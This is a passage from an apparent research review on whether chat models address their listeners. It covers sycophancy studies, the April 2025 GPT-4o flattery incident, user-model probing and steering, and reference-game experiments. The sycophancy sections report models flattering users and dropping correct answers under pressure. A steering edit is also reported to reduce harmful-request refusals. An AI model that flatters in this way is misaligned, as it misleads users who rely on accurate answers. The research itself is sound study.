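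Asking the model whether it cares if the poet understood can't replace these tests, because developers train models on dialogues in which the assistant sounds caring, so a model might say yes under any of the four hypotheses. The question may also change what it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with measurements of the models' internal activity. Even where the two were clearly related, activity before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for activity just after it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the activity just as much as a question about feelings. People's reports of how they communicate can be unreliable too, as the trainee doctors' mistaken belief about teach-back shows.

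The tests also don't settle much of (c) or any of (d). A model could correct the poet without the poet noticing, by drafting an email that begins "Another magazine has accepted my poem". An open correction is better evidence for (c) because it lets the poet see what the model is trying to do, though the model may not intend the poet to see this. To test (d), someone would have to hold the model to its advice and see how it responded. Schlangen would add that the speaker must have something to lose, and no reply can establish that.

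No behaviour will persuade someone who thinks that addressing a person requires being conscious or having needs. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) describes an influential view that AI systems only simulate conversation, because they lack consciousness, subjective understanding and communicative intentions like ours. Someone who holds this view can regard even a perfect record of corrections as a good simulation. These experiments also cannot refute Frankish's argument from needs, because a model that corrected every misunderstanding would still not be a living thing that depends on others.

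## Flattery: evidence from cases where pleasing and informing conflict

Researchers have run many experiments in which the reply that would please a user differs from the one that would inform them. A model that gives the pleasing reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy. The user must reveal a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply must move towards it; and the reply must become less accurate, less independent or less complete as a result. If a user shares a poem with forced rhymes and mentions that it was for a grandmother's funeral, a model can offer condolences without being sycophantic, but praising the rhymes would be sycophantic.

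### How researchers measure it

One kind of test checks whether a model's answers match an opinion the user has stated or implied. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of imaginary users, such as a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science at MIT, followed by questions about politics, philosophy or language research. Some models gave the answer that suited the biography more than 90% of the time, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, but a model that gives two users opposite answers to the same question can't be telling both of them what it takes to be true.

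In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found similar behaviour in five chat models that wrote free-form answers. The researchers asked the models to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and changed only what users claimed about the work. The models were more positive when users claimed to like it. The researchers also questioned the models' correct answers to see whether the models would abandon them. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studies of this kind have found chat models dropping correct answers on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and how the user objects.

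Sharma and colleagues then examined the human comparisons of replies that developers use for preference training. Raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models trained on their choices sometimes gave higher scores to such answers too. Preference training can therefore reward flattery even if nobody intends it to.

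Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, test for a less obvious kind of flattery, which protects the user's self-image. They use Goffman's idea of face, the favourable image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. A reply can protect someone's face by approving of what they did, or by avoiding correction and firm advice. Cheng and colleagues put 3,027 personal questions to eight models and compared the replies with human-written answers.

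| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect, hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not of changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

Another test used posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel or misdeed and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's top comment blamed the poster, the models still sided with the poster in 42% of cases on average. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

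Comparing models with people needs some care. Online commenters may be blunter than a friend or a doctor would be, and a reassuring reply to an anxious question is often a good one. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human answers as correct. A stricter test presents the same quarrel from each side in separate conversations. If a model tells both parties they did nothing wrong, its answers contradict each other regardless of who was to blame, so the test doesn't need human answers as a standard.

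### How recent models score

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran both kinds of forum test on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sending the same prompts through each company's chat website and its programming interface. The websites were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times as high. But DeepSeek cleared both parties to a quarrel of blame in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface and in 43% through the website.

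Websites often add instructions, memory or safety systems, so the same model may flatter more or less on a website than through its programming interface (API). Klem and Peters didn't identify which of these additions made the difference. Their result also suggests that other studies may not reflect what most users encounter, since a review they cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had relied mainly on the API, which most users never see.

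*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged whether the behaviour in a short story was wrong, received one line of disagreement from the user, then answered again. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Huang and Zhang also repeated every exchange without the user's line. The table shows how many percentage points the line added to the rate of changed verdicts.

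| Model | User states the opposite verdict fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the verdict without offering another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the ten models in the main comparison, how far a stated opinion moved a model was almost unrelated to how far a mere challenge moved it (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01). Claude Opus 5 did not move, even on stories where its verdicts varied between attempts. Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch between tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on their measure, but an earlier study of how models change their answers under pressure had ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic.

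These results fit a collection of habits better than a single desire to please that varies only in strength from model to model. On this explanation, a particular model's training has strengthened some of the habits and weakened others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

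OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable replies.

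Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

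The episode supports the approval account in one respect, because the model apparently became more flattering when OpenAI gave more weight to what users liked in the moment. It also shows that a reward can restrain flattery, as OpenAI's main signal had before the change. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

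### Training a model to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report a controlled experiment using 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, which contained 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content, then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies.

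The warm models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions, and more often endorsed common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

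Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Apart from the smallest Llama model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 7.0 points. Most importantly, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The effect therefore came from warmth, or from something that accompanied it in the rewritten replies.

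During this training, the models only learned to imitate examples and nobody rated their replies, yet they became more likely to agree with false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the text models learn from may contain many cases of people being less candid in order to be kind, or that earlier preference training may have linked kindness with being less candid. Under either explanation, a model can flatter without predicting what a grader will reward, much as an actor playing a sympathetic friend might soften the truth.

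In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and asked each character to agree with a range of opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often. But models usually agreed less in character than as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an assistant and an average of 0.05 in character, on a scale where 1 means agreeing every time. Shah and colleagues scored the replies automatically, largely by keyword, so the figures are rough, but they fit Marks and colleagues' idea that much of what a model says depends on the character it presents.

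### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

Developers can also train models to flatter less. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues generated simple examples in which a user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, and trained models on them briefly. The models then agreed less with users' opinions on new questions. Other researchers subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward during preference training. But Cheng and colleagues found that some of the ways models protect a user's self-image were hard to remove with either instructions or further training.

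A drop in agreement doesn't always mean that a model informs people better, since a model that contradicted everyone would also score well on some of these tests. Huang and Zhang therefore used arithmetic problems with known answers. After the user objected, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up correct answers without any written working, a difference that a count of changed answers would not show.

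### Flattery in models that nobody has rated

Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in base models, which is evidence that preference training is not its only source. Sycophancy was about the same in models with no reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's own replies) as in models with a good deal of it. Perez and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because internet text contains many discussions among people who share the same views. A model that has learned to continue such discussions will produce agreement without seeking anybody's approval.

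Later findings conflicted. Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in large base models, and found more after instruction tuning. A researcher who repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy increase during reinforcement learning, but the model they studied was already sycophantic before that training began.

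*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* explains much of this disagreement by separating how strongly a remark influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The researchers compared 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training, all on multiple-choice questions. They measured the influence of a remark as the change in the model's odds:

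influence = ln[P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)] before the remark − the same quantity after it

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.15, a lead of 4 to 1. If a user's remark makes the wrong answer six times as likely relative to the model's own, the wrong answer takes the lead. A chat model that gives the two answers 0.90 and 0.03 starts with a lead of 30 to 1. The same remark reduces that lead to 5 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. The remark's influence is ln 6, or about 1.8, in both cases, but only the base model changes its answer. Later training did make the models much firmer, so counting changed answers can make chat models look more independent than they are.

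On this measure, every base model already gave weight to a claim that came with the question, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. But when the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, including some it had held firmly.

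The word "sycophancy" therefore covers at least two behaviours with different origins. Models can learn from text alone to go along with a claim in a question, whereas backing down when challenged seems to come mainly from later training. Backing down need not come from training on ratings, however. In one model family, it was most common after training on example dialogues, and preference training reduced it, while in another it grew at each stage. These results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training added little on average to the sycophancy already present after training on examples.

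Raters also had some indirect influence on the base models in this study. Developers trained these models on recent text, which includes many conversations with earlier chatbots that had been through preference training. This cannot explain Perez and colleagues' result, because their models predate ChatGPT. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* followed 30 lines of models through training and found that a base model's behaviour reveals little about which particular questions the finished model will give way on, which is another reason not to trace everything back to the base model.

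### When giving way is reasonable

A speaker who changes an answer after hearing from a listener may have learned something. The students who described Michael moved towards Armin's opinion partly because they trusted his judgement. Psychologists distinguish conforming to keep the peace from conforming because someone else may know better. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate these two motives in language models by measuring how uncertain each model was before anyone disagreed with it.

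They put each question to a model 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. They then asked the model to choose between its first answer and a new, incorrect option. The table shows how often models switched.

| Subject | GPT-5.4, always the same answer before | GPT-5.4, varying answers before | Average of seven models, same answer | Average of seven models, varying answers |
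|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models deferred more to a stated opinion when they were uncertain, as a sensible listener would. Huang and Zhang found the same in more recent models. The share of verdicts that a stated opinion changed was about 40 percentage points higher when a model's own judgements of a story were divided than when they were all the same.

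Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much deference is reasonable. Suppose a user is seven times as likely to name an option if it is right as if it is wrong. The user's word should multiply the odds of that option by seven. A model that gives its own answer 50% and the user's answer 40% should switch, because the odds become 5.6 to 1 in favour of the user's answer. If the model gives its own answer 99% and the user's 0.3%, it should not switch, because its own answer still leads by about 47 to 1. Reasonable deference therefore depends on how reliable the user is and how firm the model's answer was, and it should rarely overturn a firm answer.

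Some behaviour in base models resembles treating a user's claim as evidence. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a claim in the question shifted the odds by broadly similar factors whether the model's confidence in its answer was high or low, much as Bayes' rule requires. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation. Since a mention is not evidence, part of the apparent deference was only a tendency to repeat what was in the prompt.

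Deference does not explain how the models behaved in conversation. When users replied to an answer with "I think the answer is" and named a wrong option, the later versions of OLMo-2 abandoned all of their firmest correct answers, and Llama 3.1 abandoned nearly all of its own. The final Qwen2.5 model abandoned almost all its shaky answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones, so training need not make a model give in regardless of how firm its answer was. All these models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering.

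Guo and colleagues call it pure sycophancy when a model that gave the same answer every time then changes it. Their main test doesn't quite justify the term, because they only asked the model to consider another option, without saying that the user believed in it. A model might switch because it takes the request as a hint that its first answer was wrong. They also attributed the suggestion to the user or to an expert such as the attending physician, and models generally deferred more to the expert. Deferring to a physician about a diagnosis could be flattery, but most people would also call it good sense.

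### What users notice

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers rarely ask how people perceive replies labelled sycophantic. A sycophant is ordinarily someone who tries to win favour insincerely, but the studies it reviews count changed answers, compare replies to different imaginary users or have another model judge the results. None measured whether people found the replies flattering. The paper recommends plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured this.

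The objection applies to the claim that models please their users, because counting changed answers cannot establish that users are pleased. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may want reassurance that the answer is right, and would be annoyed if the model dropped it. But the objection does not affect the claim that sycophantic models fail to inform, because a wrong answer about a medicine misleads the patient whether or not the patient feels flattered.

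Research suggests that users often like sycophantic replies without recognising them as sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better, were more willing to use the model again, and considered it less biased. Asking users whether a model flattered them would therefore miss cases in which they liked the flattery but did not notice it.

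Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment in which 557 people had to work out the rule behind a three-number sequence. The first example was 2, 4, 6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants told a chatbot what they thought the rule was, and it gave them another sequence. A participant who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the rule, so it wouldn't show that the guess was wrong.

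When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 behaved as it normally did. About as few found it when the researchers told GPT-5.1 to confirm people's guesses, and people's confidence grew by a similar amount in both cases. When the researchers told it to praise participants enthusiastically, but not which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule. Examples that agreed with people's guesses therefore hindered them more than praise did, even though every example could be accurate.

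### Whose approval the models seek, if anyone's

Some models sometimes put agreeing with users above informing them, which undermines the claim that a chat model always aims at its listener's understanding. But sycophancy doesn't prove that a model addresses nobody, since a flatterer who praises a poem to get an invitation is still talking to the poet.

This evidence does not show that every reply aims to please. GPT-5.4 kept its answer at least 70% of the time in every part of Guo and colleagues' main test, and Claude Opus 5 did not give in to either kind of disagreement in Huang and Zhang's test. Murthy and colleagues looked for a pattern of sycophancy in the weights behind models' polite remarks and found no strong example. Many ordinary questions, such as what a villanelle is, also contain no opinion to agree with, so a model's behaviour under pressure is poor evidence of what guides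 its answers to them.

The experiments also don't establish whose approval, if anyone's, explains the flattery. Suppose the poet calls the last stanza the strongest, and the model agrees for that reason. It might be trying to please the poet, giving the kind of answer that raters have rewarded, or playing an obliging character, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models may have been. In most sycophancy tests, the user appears to want agreement and past raters have tended to favour it, so all three explanations predict the same reply.

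## Whether models track what a particular listener knows

A model talking to a poet needs information about them whether it aims to inform or flatter them. It has to register what the poet already knows to explain a villanelle well, and what they hope to hear to flatter them well. Researchers have looked for such information inside networks and studied whether models use it when interacting with a partner.

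### Reading and changing a model's information about its user

As a network processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts a fact from these numbers. For each possible answer, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers fit the weights on conversations for which they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones.

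A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the user, but not that the model uses it. Someone's accent may reveal where they grew up without affecting what they decide to say. Similarly, activations might reflect a user's education only because educated people tend to use certain words.

A steering intervention tests whether the information affects the model's replies. Researchers subtract the model's average activations in conversations with beginners from its average activations in conversations with experts. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it processes a new message should make it treat the user more like an expert, even though the message hasn't changed. If the replies change as predicted, and change much less when researchers add random numbers of the same overall size, the information has a causal effect on the replies. Requirement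 (a), fitting the reply to the listener, depends on this effect because a model has to use the information as well as have it.

Holmov and colleagues asked three small chat models multiple-choice questions about the users in about 58,000 conversations and prompts, in order to compress a model's information about its user into 128 numbers. The questions covered 13 attributes, including education, income, emotional state, and whether the user wanted the truth or confirmation.

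They then trained two sets of weights without changing the models. The first set reduces the activations at the end of a conversation to 128 numbers. The second writes those numbers into a copy of the model that receives a question about the user but not the conversation. They continued training until the copy's answers closely resembled the original's. The copy's only information about the user came from the 128 numbers.

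The table compares these numbers with the raw activations. A perfect probe score is 1, and probes on random numbers scored about 0.32. The steering columns show how often an edit changed the model's answer about the user.

| Model | Probe score, 128 numbers | Probe score, raw activations | Steering, 128 numbers | Steering, raw activations | Steering, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
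| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Probes read the raw activations slightly better, but steering with them had much less effect. So how well a probe reads something is a poor guide to how easily researchers can use it to change the model's behaviour.

The steering figures alone don't establish (a), because they come from answers to questions about a user, not replies to that user. Holmov and colleagues also give examples of replies in which an edit changed the main character of a story or the film that a model recommended, with the prompt unchanged. Llama normally refused 98% of harmful requests, but only 62% when the researchers made its estimate of the user's intentions more benign. Random edits, and edits to its estimate of the user's gender, reduced refusals only to 87%. Changing the model's estimate of a user can therefore change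 what it says to them.

This information may be quite coarse. In all three models, the edits that made a user seem more benign, more trusting of AI, more tolerant of errors and friendlier were nearly identical. A model that doesn't separate these attributes might treat a poet who distrusts chatbots a little like someone who means harm. None of the 13 attributes was the user's knowledge of a subject. The closest were education and the complexity of the user's reasoning, but a well-educated poet may never have heard of a villanelle.

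They also found that probes trained on explicit statements, such as a user saying that they don't have much money, scored 0.98 or more on similar statements but about 0.4 on the impressions that models formed from ordinary conversations. An experiment in which users state what they know may therefore miss how a model infers this from how they write.

A causal user model could also serve flattery. If a model represents the poet as wanting confirmation, it might use this to agree that the last stanza is the strongest, or to take more care over how it delivers bad news. One test would be to raise the model's estimate that the poet wants confirmation. It would look like flattery if this changed the verdict on the stanza, and like tact if it only made the wording gentler. Holmov and colleagues didn't test this, and their results bear much more on (a) than on (b), aiming at the listener's understanding.

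### Whether models settle on shared names with a partner

What a listener knows changes during a conversation, and a speaker has to keep track of it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues give the example of Bo, who asks whether Aya needs help with anything. Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which suggests that Bo could do it, but then adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. Bo should then drop the idea, or at least check with Cai. In 271 cases of this kind, the strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, recognised some types of hint as well as people did. But models struggled to beat chance on hints from recorded everyday conversations, and were worse than people at noticing that a speaker had withdrawn a hint.

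Matching games test the same skill in the speaker. The students could call an abstract shape "the ice skater" because they had already agreed on which shape the name meant, an agreement psychologists call a conceptual pact. A stranger wouldn't understand the name, so to use it well the speaker has to keep track of what this particular partner has understood.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten abstract figures to each other over five rounds, taking turns to describe and to choose. After each choice, both partners saw whether it was correct. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of partner they had.

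| Pair | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Words per description, first round | Words per description, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 started poorly but ended up more accurate than people. The poor start shows that they did not understand each other simply by being the same model, so they must have used what happened in earlier rounds. But they hardly shortened their descriptions, and GPT-5 did much worse with people than with another copy of itself. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 relied more on geometry. Human partners often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not take up.

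One exploratory result bears directly on (b). A speaker who wants to be understood should keep a description that worked and change one that failed. People tended to do this, and so did GPT-5 when its partner was another copy of itself. But with a human partner, GPT-5 was not reliably more likely to reuse a successful description than a failed one.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. It then reused successful descriptions more often, and its messages were about as short as people's. Accuracy with human partners improved but stayed well below that of two people playing together. GPT-5 could therefore build on what had worked with a human partner, but did not do so reliably until its instructions changed. The remaining gap may arise because GPT-5 and its partners see different things in the figures.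 That would make understanding harder, as it does between people from very different backgrounds, but would not show that GPT-5 wasn't trying to be understood.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let partners chat freely while they put pictures of 12 baskets in order four times. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, while that of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. The GPT-5.2 pairs used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer later. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at about 85% and dropped by roughly 15 points a round. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and kept adding new wording in later rounds.

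The task setup may partly explain the decline. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, and they turned off its reasoning. In a later comparison of prompts, Zeng and colleagues kept the earlier pictures in the record, and pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 models were highly accurate. Other details also differed, so the missing pictures are only a likely explanation.

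In that comparison, length also depended strongly on the instructions. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to be concise but informative, a pair used about 710 words a round. When they told it to make descriptions as short as possible, the total fell by 76%. By the fifth round it was naming each basket in about three words, such as "bunny red eye", and accuracy remained at 97.5%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, but GPT-5.5 seems to have been much better at following an order to be brief than at working out from a general principle when a brief description would be enough.

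Long descriptions are only weak evidence against (b). People shorten their descriptions partly to save themselves the effort of talking, and a model doesn't have that reason. Someone who spells everything out every time may still want to be understood. But reading takes effort too, so a speaker who considered the listener would have some reason to stop repeating what the listener already knew.

Shared wording can be just as misleading, because two copies of a model may choose the same words without having agreed on them. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by combining rounds from different pairs, matched so that both speakers are describing the same shape at a similar stage. Wording that belongs to a particular pair should disappear when the pairs are mixed. Among people, roughly one turn in five contained shared wording, and mixing the pairs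 removed nearly all of it. Among GPT-5 pairs, about 98% of turns contained shared wording, whether or not the partners had a common history.

GPT-5 would therefore have seemed to agree with almost any other copy, not just its partner. However, this control was unlikely to detect names specific to one pair, because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly every turn was bound to share something with the partner's. The result fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues if GPT-5 pairs learn from earlier rounds which long description works, but don't develop a name that only the two partners would understand. According to *TRACE* (2026), people in a similar game improved from 78% to 96%, while pairs drawn from five earlier models, released in 2024 and 2025, formed no comparable names.

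Models also have trouble following the names for things that people develop with each other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave seven models transcripts of people matching pictures. The large commercial models identified between 46% and 76% of the pictures, and reading more rounds by the same pair didn't steadily help. The people in the conversations got every picture right, but they could ask questions. A fairer comparison is with an earlier experiment, using different materials, in which human listeners who heard everything but could not speak improved from about 80% to about 90%.

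### Asking and checking

Speakers can also find out what a listener knows by asking. Zeng, Li and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs which found that models initiated checks of understanding far less often than people did, and that early failures to check predicted later trouble. Telling models to ask doesn't always solve the problem. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models to request clarification when they were unsure which object a speaker meant, but the models often failed to ask a suitable question when they were uncertain.

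GPT-5.2 had the opposite fault in the basket task. Its instructions suggested confirming when necessary, but in some sessions it asked for confirmation at the end of every turn. Sometimes it got a sensible answer and still chose the wrong basket. Asking every time, whatever the listener has said, is more like a routine than an attempt to find out what the listener has understood. Counting questions is therefore a poor test of (b). A better test, as with corrections, is whether the model asks more often when there is something to clear up.

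How a model responds to its partner's questions also matters. Zeng and colleagues describe a puzzle experiment in which GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to clarify what it had said when people asked, and kept to its assumptions after they corrected it. People adopted its names for things more often than it adopted theirs. In the basket task, some people who tried to question GPT-5.2 about its descriptions seemed to conclude that asking was no use and gave up. So when a person and a model do reach an understanding, the person may have done most of the adjusting.

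Asking questions can also win approval. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that users who answer a model's clarifying questions may feel better understood and check its next answer less carefully, even if it still contains errors. A model that learned to ask because users like it could leave the poet feeling understood without understanding the poet's problem. A better measure is whether the questions improve the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant trained to ask about incomplete requests and reports that, in tests with people, its results came closer to the intended one than the untrained assistant's did. It also used about half as many tokens, mainly because it reasoned less before replying.

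### Recognising a suitable remark and producing one

A model might know what would suit a listener and still not say it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well 14 models judged remarks with how well they produced them. If someone asks how old the current king of France is, for example, a good answer points out that France has no king. On one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers, but correctly classified more than 30% of the answers it had to judge.

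Many of the models were better at judging sentences than at producing them, but the strongest ones often were not. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between words such as "a" and "the" according to what a listener could take for granted, they always chose correctly. Their accuracy was 14 and 18 percentage points lower, respectively, when they judged sentences that someone else had completed. One model may therefore say the wrong thing because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and another because it fails to use that knowledge. A model that judges other people's remarks well may still choose its own words poorly.

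*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) shows more directly that a model can fail to use some of what it knows about listeners. In its game, a speaker is given a number from 0 to 100 on a scale such as hot to cold, and gives a clue to help a listener guess it. For 70, which is on the cold side, one person suggested "early winter". The best models guessed numbers from people's clues about as accurately as people did.

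Models wrote better clues with a step from the Rational Speech Act model, in which the same language model also acted as the listener. The model could therefore already predict a good deal about how listeners would interpret a clue, but it didn't make full use of this when it wrote one without that step. Kwon found something similar in the models that registered what a user wanted but did not act on it by default. Having information about listeners is one part of (a), and models seem better at that than at using the information.

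### Rewarding comprehension instead of approval

If ordinary training leaves this knowledge partly unused, developers could reward models for being understood. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports doing this in matching games. Models rewarded only when the listener chose correctly learned to repeat whole messages that had worked, and never shortened them. With an added penalty for longer messages, which played the role that effort plays for people, the models began with a detailed description and later dropped details the listener no longer needed.

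Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, used a more detailed signal, an estimate of where a listener would look after each word of a description. Their speaker, a small open model called Molmo, was given a photograph with a box around one object and had to describe the object so that someone else could find it. The gaze estimates came from a second model, which took the photograph and the description as input. Wright and Suhr trained this model on nearly 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to descriptions.

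In one version of the training, each word earned a reward according to how far it moved the estimated gaze towards the object:

reward = (distance before the word − distance after it) / distance at the start

Suppose the gaze starts 400 pixels from a man in a pink shirt. If "man" brings it to 300 pixels, the reward for that word is 0.25. If "pink" then brings it to 100 pixels, the reward is 0.5, and if "shirt" brings it to the man, the reward is 0.25. The rewards for a successful description add up to 1, so any words after the gaze reaches him get no reward.

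Another version rewarded every word if the gaze reached the object at any point. For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained speakers with a listener model that was not trained on eye movements. This model chose an object either after each word or only at the end. They then tested the speakers on people, who heard the descriptions and clicked on the object they thought the speaker meant.

| Speaker | Success with people | Words | Seconds to find the object |
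|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Estimated gaze, reward for each step towards the object | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Estimated gaze, reward for reaching the object at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary listener, reward for each step towards the object | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary listener, reward for a correct final guess | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People's own descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

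Wright and Suhr report that one speaker trained with estimated gaze cut its descriptions from 15.4 words to 4.0 and succeeded about as often as before. Another had the largest gain in success from this training, 4.8 percentage points, but used 9.5 words. The highest success rate among the models came from rewarding only the final guess, which made descriptions longer than they were before training.

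Most of the reduction in length also appeared with the ordinary listener, so it seems to come more from rewarding each step than from the eye movements. The eye movements may have made the descriptions more natural, because the gaze-trained speaker with the shortest descriptions relied mostly on location, as people did. But training with gaze also made descriptions more ambiguous. For a bowl of sauce that a person had called "bowl on bottom left", this speaker wrote only "Bottom-left".

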